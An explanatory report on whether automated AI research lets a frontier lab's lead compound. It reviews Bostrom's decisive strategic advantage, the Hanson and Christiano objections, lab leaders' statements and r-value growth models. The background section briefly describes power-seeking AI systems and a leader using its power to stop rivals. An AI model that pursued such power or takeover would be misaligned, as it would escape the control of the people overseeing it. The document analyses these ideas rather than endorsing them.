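# AI lab leaders' claims that automating AI research makes a lead self-reinforcing

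## Background: the argument that AI which does AI research favours whoever is ahead

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Heads of several companies that build the most capable AI systems have said, some more firmly than others, that it could turn a small lead over competitors into a large or lasting one. The argument is that once AI does the research, the company with the best AI also has the best researchers, who build still better AI, so its lead grows. A lead that grows because of the advantage it gives is called *self-reinforcing*. Both the idea and the dispute about it are older than any of these companies.

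### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Researchers start work on a new model by proposing changes they think will improve it, such as a different mix of training text or a new network design. Engineers write the code to implement them. The lab then runs experiments, training small models with and without each change and comparing them on tests, and discards most of the changes. The rest go into the large training run, in which many thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. Further training, partly on human ratings and partly on problems whose answers a computer can check, turns the result into a usable assistant or agent.

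Research labour and compute both limit how fast AI progresses. Compute is the chips and processing time that a lab needs to train models, run them and do experiments. Research can produce better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. A lab that uses AI systems to do research gains labour but not chips, and those systems need chips to run.

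Coding was the first part of AI research that AI took over. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reported that, around the end of 2025, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code could write and revise software on their own for an hour or more, while people still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research.

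Deciding what counts as progress is probably the hardest of those jobs to hand over. The magazine's example of a machine that improved itself is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times. Within days it could beat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. The rules of Go determine who won each game, but a lab has no such rule for deciding whether a new training method deserves a month of its chips.

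Recursive self-improvement is the further stage at which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Journalists often use the term more loosely. In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* applied it to models that keep learning after their training ends, but a model could do that without designing another one.

### Good's explosion and Bostrom's race

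The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965, in a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good therefore concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". In this passage, Good compares machines with people and does not discuss a second laboratory some months behind the first.

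The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the second laboratory in, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The title word means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, though lab leaders define AGI in different ways. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes days to months and a slow one takes years or more. (Bostrom's own scale was more generous: months or years counted as "moderate", and only decades or centuries as "slow".)

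Bostrom's argument about takeoff speed depends on two quantities. Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI reaches human level, because success attracts interest and investment. He expected it to rise faster after the "crossover", when the AI itself does much of the improving. He also expected recalcitrance to fall, and concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely, without ruling out a slow one. The summary calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book.

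The next chapter is about who wins, and its central term is *decisive strategic advantage*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) defines this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project gets one if the gap between its capability and everyone else's is big enough, and a faster takeoff makes the gap bigger. In the historical technology races that Bostrom looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The relevant comparison is therefore between the length of the takeoff and the length of that lead.

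Suppose one lab is six months behind the leader and follows the same path at the same pace. If takeoff to superintelligence lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before the follower begins. If it lasts five years, the leader is only a tenth of the way through when the follower begins, so their takeoffs mostly overlap.

The follower is six months behind in both cases. This is the *time lead*: how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The *capability lead* is how much more capable the leader is than the follower at a given moment. A six-month time lead means a much larger capability lead when progress is fast than when it is slow. The capability lead can therefore grow while the time lead stays the same, so a claim that "the lead will widen" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which lead they mean.

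The leader can finish far ahead even if takeoff lasts longer than the gap between it and the follower, a point Bostrom also made. Suppose takeoff lasts a year and the follower starts six months after the leader. If progress accelerates so that most of the gain comes in the final weeks, the follower will still have made little progress when the leader finishes.

The gap also depends on factors other than speed. Grace's summary lists the diffusion of ideas, the chance that a government regulates or expropriates the winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead once a project is far enough in front. *Leakage*, the passing of a leader's ideas or model abilities to rivals, shortens the gap. It happens through publication, staff who change jobs, theft, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

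A big lead is also not necessarily permanent. According to *The polarity problem*, a draft paper about AI systems that seek power themselves, the leading system has to use its power to stop others from gaining as much while they are still too weak to defend themselves. A lab that only stayed ahead and sold its product would not have taken that step. Grace notes that an AI could be more capable than the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage if many different parties controlled the copies, as usually happens with new technologies.

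### The case for progress spread over many actors

The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing against this picture since 2008, when he debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson found it implausible that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would outrun everyone else in a *local* explosion. He did not object to the idea that machines would become better than people at nearly everything, or that growth might speed up a great deal.

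Hanson argues that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks, and that it depends on many separate parts, each of which somebody has to improve. The rest of the world is already improving these parts and selling the results. If better software makes it easier to write better software, outsiders benefit nearly as much as insiders. A project that isolates itself to keep its discoveries also cuts itself off from revenue. Grace quotes Hanson as saying that in his nine years as an AI researcher, no choice of overall architecture ever made a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting the details right mattered more.

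Large neural networks trained mostly on text now cover a very wide range of tasks with one general method, which doesn't fit well with Hanson's picture of thousands of separately improved pieces. His point about outsiders has held up better, since several labs have that method.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quantified the objection in a guest contribution to Grace's post. Christiano wrote that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

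That figure should be applied with care to lab leaders' current claims, because it measures one team against the world economy and depends on the budget. With a hundred billion dollars, the same calculation requires a hundredfold rise. A lab would need a far smaller rise still to pull away from just two or three rivals. In the discussion under the post, Christiano also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. They disagreed about how likely such changes are.

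Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that acceleration would be smooth because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military capability as the full version, which would therefore face strong competitors when it arrived. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In 2014, when Hanson reviewed Bostrom's book, the world economy was doubling about every fifteen years.

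In this debate, then, "slow" often means smooth. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the term because a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one. The researcher Tom Davidson, for example, modelled a continuous takeoff that was still quick. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year.

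Smooth progress does not determine who ends up ahead, either. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), assumes for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, a lead of between three years and about four months could do what a lead of decades did for a nation in the past. The leader could keep it partly by hoarding its discoveries, but the argument fails if leaks also speed up tenfold or more. Some months later Kokotajlo found an important flaw in one of the key arguments, which he explained and repaired in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The piece is better evidence that the question is open than that the leader wins. Its condition about leaks is close to Hanson's point about outsiders, and much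 of the disagreement is about how much of what a lab gains from its own AI reaches its rivals, and how soon.

### The four labs, and why the claim matters

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He and other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and became its chief executive in July 2025.

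Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it for more than a decade, handed over day-to-day control of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the maker of Gemini, on August 5, 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a set of messages to staff that Google published that day, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, would run it as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Most of the well-known statements from Google DeepMind date from Hassabis's time in charge, so they may not reflect Kavukcuoglu's views. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) presented the change in the context of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

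A lab that believes leads are self-reinforcing has a reason to race. If an advantage compounds, losing a month early sets a lab back more than losing a month late, and pausing for safety testing may mean losing the lead. The belief perhaps affects followers more strongly, since a company or government that expects to fall behind permanently has reason to cut corners, steal, or in the extreme case sabotage the leading project. The belief creates these incentives even if it is false, in which case labs will have given up caution to pursue an advantage that doesn't compound.

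*Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) reported in August that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI were already competing to automate AI research. A report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Axios covered in January, found that policymakers lack a reliable view of this automation and depend too heavily on what the companies volunteer. Much of this information comes from the public remarks of company leaders, who also need to persuade investors and argue for policies.

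## How to tell what a lab leader's statement claims

A chief executive who says that AI is speeding up the company's research can sound as if they had said that the company will win. These are different claims, and people who quote lab leaders often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. It helps to establish first which of these four claims a statement makes:

1. *Speed-up:* AI makes our research faster.
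2. *Growing lead:* our lead over others will increase.
3. *Permanent lead:* nobody will be able to overtake us.
4. *Wider power:* our lead will give us power beyond the AI industry.

None of these follows from the one above it without a further premise, which speakers often leave out.

### The missing premises

A speed-up widens a lab's lead only if its rivals speed up less. If every lab gets 20% more research done, their ranking stays the same.

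Amodei defended this step in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Patel asked why the lab with the best coding model did not keep its advantage, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept changing places every few months. Amodei replied that there was "an advantage that's gradually growing", and that 5% had been too little to notice. He acknowledged that several companies make coding models and that Anthropic could not fully prevent some of them from using Anthropic's models internally. Both facts weaken the premise, because they mean that rivals get some of the same speed-up.

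A company can also say that it needs automated research without saying that automated research will put it ahead. In October 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company first offers shares to the public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarised the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and understood Anthropic to claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. If Mowshowitz is right, this is a claim about what happens to a lab that fails to automate its research. If all the labs succeed, each may have needed automated research just to keep its place.

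A growing lead becomes permanent only if nothing later closes the gap. Competitors' money might close it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting", particularly as Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. Technical limits might also close the gap. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes a scenario in which today's exponential trends flatten as returns to scale diminish. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but if it happened, the leader would presumably slow down first, and followers could catch up.

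The step from a lead in AI to wider power depends on two premises, that being ahead brings economic, military or political power and that the lab keeps control of that power. A lab that only sells its models may not gain such power, and a government could take control of a lab that does gain it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing, alongside Anthropic's continuing dispute with the Pentagon.

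Some warnings about power have nothing to do with which lab is ahead. Nolan quoted Anthropic's statement in the filing that AI deployed at scale "has the potential to concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". That statement is about AI in general and could be true even if ten labs were equally advanced, so it isn't a claim that Anthropic's lead will give it power.

Speakers can also reach the later claims in other ways. Kokotajlo argued that a lead of only a few months might bring wider power if progress is fast enough. A permanent lead also need not come from automated research. In an internal email that VentureBeat quoted from the New York Times in April 2023, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that when the industry shifts to a new technology, the first company with a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first". He claims the lead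 is permanent, but attributes it to the timing of a product launch. It therefore helps to check what a speaker thinks will produce the lead.

### Who leads whom, how firmly, and on what conditions

"Our lead" can mean one lab's lead over another, a few labs' lead over everyone else, or one country's lead over another. One of these leads can grow while another shrinks or stays the same. Three American labs might overtake one another every few months while all of them pull further ahead of smaller companies. The United States might gain ground on China while its own labs stay level with each other. So if the top labs keep overtaking one another, that is evidence against a claim that one of them is pulling ahead of the rest, but hardly evidence against a claim that the group is pulling ahead of everyone else.

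The verb usually shows how firm a claim is. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's amended filing of November 2026, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. "Imminently" makes the claim urgent, but "may" leaves open whether Anthropic will meet the definition.

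Speakers sometimes attach different levels of confidence to different dates. When Patel asked when AI would match a human video editor with six months' experience in the job, Amodei said he was 95–99% sure it would happen within ten years. He described one to three years as a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing". Reporting that he was nearly certain of it within three years would wrongly attach the confidence of the first forecast to the date of the second.

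Conditions tend to come at the start of a sentence, where they are easily left out of a quotation. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that the trend towards delegating AI development to AI points to a system that can design its own successor, but only if the trend is "taken far enough, and given enough compute". The compute condition matters for a claim about leads because some labs have more compute than others.

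### To whom the leader was speaking

A company raising money has a reason to tell investors that early leads last, since that makes it urgent to invest now. Investors have been receptive to recursive self-improvement. The Information reported in June 2026 that two companies pursuing it, Recursive Superintelligence and Inherent, had raised $650 million and $50 million respectively.

A registration statement also addresses investors, but they can sue over a risk the company failed to disclose, so its lawyers include remote possibilities along with likely ones. The risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Listing a danger there is weak evidence that Anthropic expects it to materialise. The sentence about progress accelerating imminently is somewhat stronger evidence, because Anthropic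 based it on internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

A statement may have more than one audience. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. Three days later, Axios reported on *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic had written for the general public. Future shareholders could read the paper too, though the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote it for investors. When Amodei told Patel that coding tools had made Anthropic's staff much more productive, he was also describing a product that Anthropic sells.

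When a lab leader speaks to legislators, it helps to know which law the leader wants. A leader arguing for export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, has reason to stress one country's lead over another, and might say little in that setting about how their company compares with its American rivals.

### Which sources preserve the claim

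Sources differ in how well they preserve what a leader meant to claim. From best to worst, the order is roughly:

1. **The leader's own essay.** The leader chose the words and had room for every qualification.
2. **A full transcript.** It includes the question and the hesitations, although people answer less carefully than they write. Transcripts also contain mistakes. The World Economic Forum warned readers of a conversation between Amodei and Hassabis that speech recognition software had produced the text and that they should check it against the audio.
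3. **A company paper.** The wording is usually careful, but it represents the company, and the chief executive may personally believe something stronger or weaker. A registered filing belongs at about this level. Its authors are legally accountable for it, but lawyers have shaped the language.
4. **A leaked document.** The writers may have been franker than they would have been in public. Outsiders often see only a few sentences, however, and a document meant to sell something is still a sales document after it leaks.
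5. **A press paraphrase.** A journalist has chosen the verb and decided which conditions to keep.

This order doesn't indicate whether the claim is true, since a leader's careful essay can be less accurate than a journalist's summary.

Press coverage of *When AI builds itself* shows how a paraphrase can strengthen a claim. Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was "not inevitable", but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) opened by saying that AI development was moving so rapidly that "soon it will be able to advance itself without human involvement". Axios changed "could" to "will" and replaced "sooner than most institutions are prepared for", which might be many years away if institutions are slow to prepare, with "soon". It used "may" in the next paragraph,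 but someone who quoted only the opening would attribute to Anthropic a prediction it had not made.

Fortune (2026) covered the paper a day later and kept the hedges, reporting that AI had not yet crossed the threshold but "could" do so sooner than institutions were ready for. When two outlets differ like this, readers can check the original to see which is accurate. The weaker version is safer to cite if there is no original to consult, as with most leaks.

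### A worked example: Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on internal Anthropic documents it had obtained. According to VentureBeat's summary a day later, Anthropic was working to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. Fast Company Middle East identified the source as a pitch deck for the company's Series C, a round of venture funding. It was therefore written for investors whom Anthropic was asking for money, and the public knows the leaked document through excerpts.

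In a well-known sentence from the deck, Anthropic wrote that it believed companies that train the best 2025/26 models "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Just before this, it wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

Anthropic claimed that the lead would be permanent. A growing lead could still be closed eventually, but Anthropic ruled out anyone catching up in the later rounds of model building and gave no date at which the advantage would end. In its remark about the economy, Anthropic came close to claiming that the companies would gain wider power, but it described what the models could do and did not say that the companies would gain political or military power.

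Anthropic wrote of "companies", in the plural, so it predicted that a few labs would leave the rest behind. It evidently hoped to be one of them. If several companies train the best models, "anyone" most naturally means those outside the group, such as a start-up that enters the market in 2027. On that reading, Anthropic did not predict that it would pull away from OpenAI. The sentence alone doesn't rule out a stricter reading, in which "anyone" includes every competitor that falls short of the very best.

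"We believe" marks the sentence as an opinion, but the verb that follows is "will". Anthropic was more cautious about automating the economy, which it said only "could" begin. It used the firmer verb for the claim that needs more premises, perhaps because that claim gave investors a reason to hurry. The claim applies only to a company that trains one of the best models in 2025 or 2026. Training such a model would take a great deal of money, and Anthropic was asking investors for it.

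The two sentences leave the cause open. One possible explanation is automated research, since the best models could help build their successors. Another is the cost of competing, since a newcomer would have to spend billions on its first serious model, and the established labs could respond by cutting prices or releasing a better model they had held back. Revenue from automating parts of the economy could also pay for more chips than anyone else could afford. TechCrunch quoted a description of Anthropic's planned model as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", which might suggest recursive self-improvement. But it took the phrase to refer to constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against a list of written principles during training. A model trained that way learns from its own feedback, but people still design the method and the next model.

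The deck is good evidence that Anthropic told investors in 2023 to expect a small group of labs to gain a permanent lead, but it is not evidence that Anthropic expected automated research to cause that lead.

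## How to work out whether faster research widens a lead

When a lab leader attributes a growing lead to automated research, a few simple models help test whether automation would have that effect. They are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they assume smooth progress, while real labs improve in jumps and sometimes back the wrong idea. But they show which quantities matter, and researchers have published estimates of some of them.

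### Two labs on the same curve

Suppose two labs have the same staff, chips and methods, but one started three months after the other. The time lead stays at three months however fast the labs progress, but the capability lead depends on their speed.

One way to measure the capability lead is by *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when a lab needs half as much compute to train an equally capable model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the test scores of 179 models on a single scale and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency rises by a factor of 6^0.25, or 1.57, in three months, so a follower three months behind would need 57% more compute than the leader to train an equally capable model today. The faster rates in the table are hypothetical.

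| Efficiency gain per year | Doublings per year | Efficiency ratio between labs three months apart | Same gap as a share of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 2.6 | 1.57 | about a seventh |
| 60× | 5.9 | 2.78 | about a third |
| 600× | 9.2 | 4.95 | about half |

The last column converts the ratios into a more familiar measure, using Ho and colleagues' estimate of how much capability rises with compute. The conversion assumes that both labs train with the same amount of compute and differ only in their methods.

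The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It depends on how much extra compute improves a model when nothing else changes. Ho and colleagues could estimate this from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, and their results ranged from no gain to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, labs three months apart would already differ by a factor of 2.66, almost as much as in the table's second row.

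In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) warns that self-improving AI would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The two-lab model supports the claim that the gap would widen, at least until progress levels off and the follower reaches the same plateau three months after the leader.

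### When progress feeds on itself

In the two-lab model, the speed of progress is simply given. To find out whether automated research would raise it, economists adapt an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology grows:

g = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of efficiency, g is its growth rate, R is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many do less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find once researchers have found the easy ones. If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises, because A^(−β) falls.

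Automation changes R. A lab that doubles the efficiency of its AI can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so if AI does all the research, R is proportional to A times compute, C. Putting that into the equation, and letting θ absorb the constant of proportionality, gives:

g = θ · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

If compute stays fixed, growth speeds up when λ is larger than β, stays steady when they are equal and slows down when λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and ask whether r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but the condition for acceleration is the same.)

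Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give an example. A lab starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the lab can therefore run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Those doublings last three months and four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The first still lasts two months, but the second lasts one and a half and the third just over one. If this pattern never stopped, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Nobody expects that, since software must have some limit, but efficiency could still rise a lot before reaching it.

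Ord points out that this kind of model describes an explosion in the *amount* of AI labour, because A measures how efficiently a lab can run its AI, not how intelligent the AI is. A lab could also use its research to make the AI more intelligent, and presumably would if that helped more, so the equation may understate what is possible.

If the same equation describes both labs and they have the same compute, they follow the same curve, three months apart. When r is above 1, the curve gets steeper, so the capability lead grows while the time lead stays at three months. When r is below 1, the curve flattens and the capability lead shrinks. A chief executive who proves that AI progress has become self-sustaining has therefore shown that a three-month lead will matter more, but not that the lead will get longer.

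### How large r is

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are hard to measure.

Eth and Davidson began with a study of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI. Each time the number of researchers in the field doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson thought these figures missed some of the gains in capability, and put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments and an AI workforce on fixed hardware would not. Within that range, progress could either slow down or accelerate.

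Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the median at 1.2, with a wider range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started from the same 1.4 and doubled it, because more efficient training also lets a lab train more capable models. They raised the result to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They then reduced it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have the easy ideas that each new scale of hardware makes available, and to 1.2 because they expected returns to get worse by 2030. Most of these steps are judgements. Without the initial doubling, the calculation would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

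*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. It calculates that if r stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At that pace there would be ten times as many doublings a year as today, far more than in any row of the table, and a three-month lead would give an efficiency ratio between the two labs of 6^2.5, or about 88.

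These estimates agree, but they are less independent than they seem. Most rely on data or analysis from Epoch AI, and Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the review.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count chips as well as people as research effort. Staff numbers and computing capacity at the frontier labs have each grown roughly threefold a year, and they take efficiency to have grown at the same rate, which gives a value of about 1. If efficiency has instead grown sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the same calculation gives 1.6, well above the threshold of 1.

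All these values of r apply to a future in which AI does all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a different threshold for the present, when AI does only part of it. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on this index than Claude Opus 4.7. Progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point raised a lab's research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% per point since February 2025, and they consider this generous because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. They also think the figure is rising, so they do not rule out that labs will cross the threshold soon.

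### Leakage

So far, the follower has learned nothing from the leader. A second equation allows for leakage. Let x be the natural logarithm of the capability ratio, so that x is zero when the labs are level. Then:

dx/dt = (α − s) · x

The coefficient α measures how much a lead adds to the leader's growth, and s measures how fast rivals close the gap. The lead compounds only if α is larger than s.

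The two labs in the first row of the table have a ratio of 1.57. In both cases below, α is 1 per year, so the leader benefits equally from its own AI, and only s, the rate of leakage, differs. If s is 0.5, copying alone would take rivals about 17 months to close half the gap. The ratio rises to 2.1 after one year and 3.4 after two. After two years, a follower that still improved sixfold a year would need about eight months to reach the level the leader had reached by then, up from three months at the start. If s is 1.5, copying alone would close half the gap in five and a half months. The ratio falls to 1.3 after one year and 1.2 after two, when the time lead is about five weeks.

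For two labs with equal compute and a small gap between them, the growth equation gives α = (λ − β) · g. This is positive only if r is above 1, and it grows with the pace of progress. Davidson and Houlden's middle values imply that after full automation, software would at first double about every 11 days, with each doubling about 3% shorter than the last. That makes α about 1.1 per year, so the capability lead would grow unless copying alone could close half of it within about seven and a half months. Davidson and Houlden also expect r to fall as software approaches its limits. Once r drops below 1, α turns negative and the gap narrows even if nothing leaks.

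If two labs are three months apart on the same curve and nothing leaks, the time lead stays at three months. Any leakage shortens it, even while the capability lead is growing. To widen its time lead, a lab needs something that its follower will still lack when the follower reaches the same point.

A constant rate of leakage is also a simplification. Some discoveries leak after a fairly fixed delay, for example when a company releases a product and others figure out how it works. If everything the leader knows reaches its rivals after six months, the time lead can never exceed six months. But six months of progress is a factor of 2.4 at sixfold a year and a factor of 24 at 600-fold a year. If progress became much faster, leaks that keep a lead short today might still allow a very large gap in capability. To prevent that, leaks would have to speed up too, and Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive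 lead depended on whether they would.

The equation also leaves out luck. A high α makes the leader harder to catch, but a follower that makes an important discovery can still overtake it. If α is larger than s, the new leader's advantage then starts to compound.

### What could give the leader an extra advantage

More compute is the most obvious candidate. A better AI model earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips help produce the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and consider it self-evident that the loop already operates in individual companies.

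In the growth equation, a lab with twice the compute of an equally efficient rival grows 2^λ times as fast. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 as their middle value for λ, which makes the lab's growth about 52% faster. If r is exactly 1 and the follower improves sixfold a year, the leader improves fifteenfold, and its time lead lengthens by about six months every year. The lead grows on both measures, unlike in the model with identical labs.

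However, a lead is a slower and less certain route to more compute than this suggests. Data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs fund most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue, so a follower with rich backers can buy as many chips as the leader. The advantage then goes to the lab that can raise the most money, and its ability to do so may or may not depend on being ahead.

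The loop through revenue also requires AI to get better at the work customers pay for. AI may improve more at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as making training code run faster, than at that work. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A lab in that position would pull ahead in efficiency, but its sales might benefit little.

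A lab can also keep its best model in-house. Its researchers then have a tool that rivals cannot buy, which raises α, and rivals cannot train on the model's outputs, which lowers s. But the lab gives up the revenue from selling the model, which could have bought more chips. Which choice widens the lead more depends on whether AI labour or compute is holding research back.

### The work that AI cannot yet do

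Even a very large AI workforce speeds up only the work it can do. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it k times as fast, the total speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does 80% of the work a hundred times faster, research as a whole becomes only 4.8 times faster. With infinitely fast AI, it would become five times faster, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before.

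This limit keeps α low while people do much of the work, but it also means that small differences in how much labs have automated matter more as automation nears completion. Suppose AI works a hundred times faster than people at two labs. If one lab has automated 60% of its research and the other 50%, the first works about 24% faster. If the shares are 90% and 80%, the first works nearly twice as fast. Labs could therefore stay close together through most of the process and separate near the end.

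*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a similar limit into a growth model by treating research tasks as complements, so more output from one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. In this model, better technology lets each chip supply more research labour and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Efficiency alone would run into Amdahl's limit, so to keep accelerating, a lab also needs AI that takes over the remaining tasks.

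The same arithmetic applies to what the research improves. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the two parts cost the same at the start, making one of them free would only halve the total cost. They expect this to produce spurts of progress that end when the part AI can't improve makes up most of the cost. During a spurt, a lab could appear to be pulling away permanently.

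### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

Research also needs experiments, which need chips. If a thousand automated researchers share the compute that ten people used before, most of them may have to wait for results.

Davidson and Houlden take a middle position. They imagine a lab that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. In their model, labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and progress becomes about 15 times as fast. Their simulations use a median of eight times, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easier gains.

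Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from labs' past choices how well labour can replace compute. Their data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If labs responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures the strength of this response. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, a lab needs them in fixed proportions.

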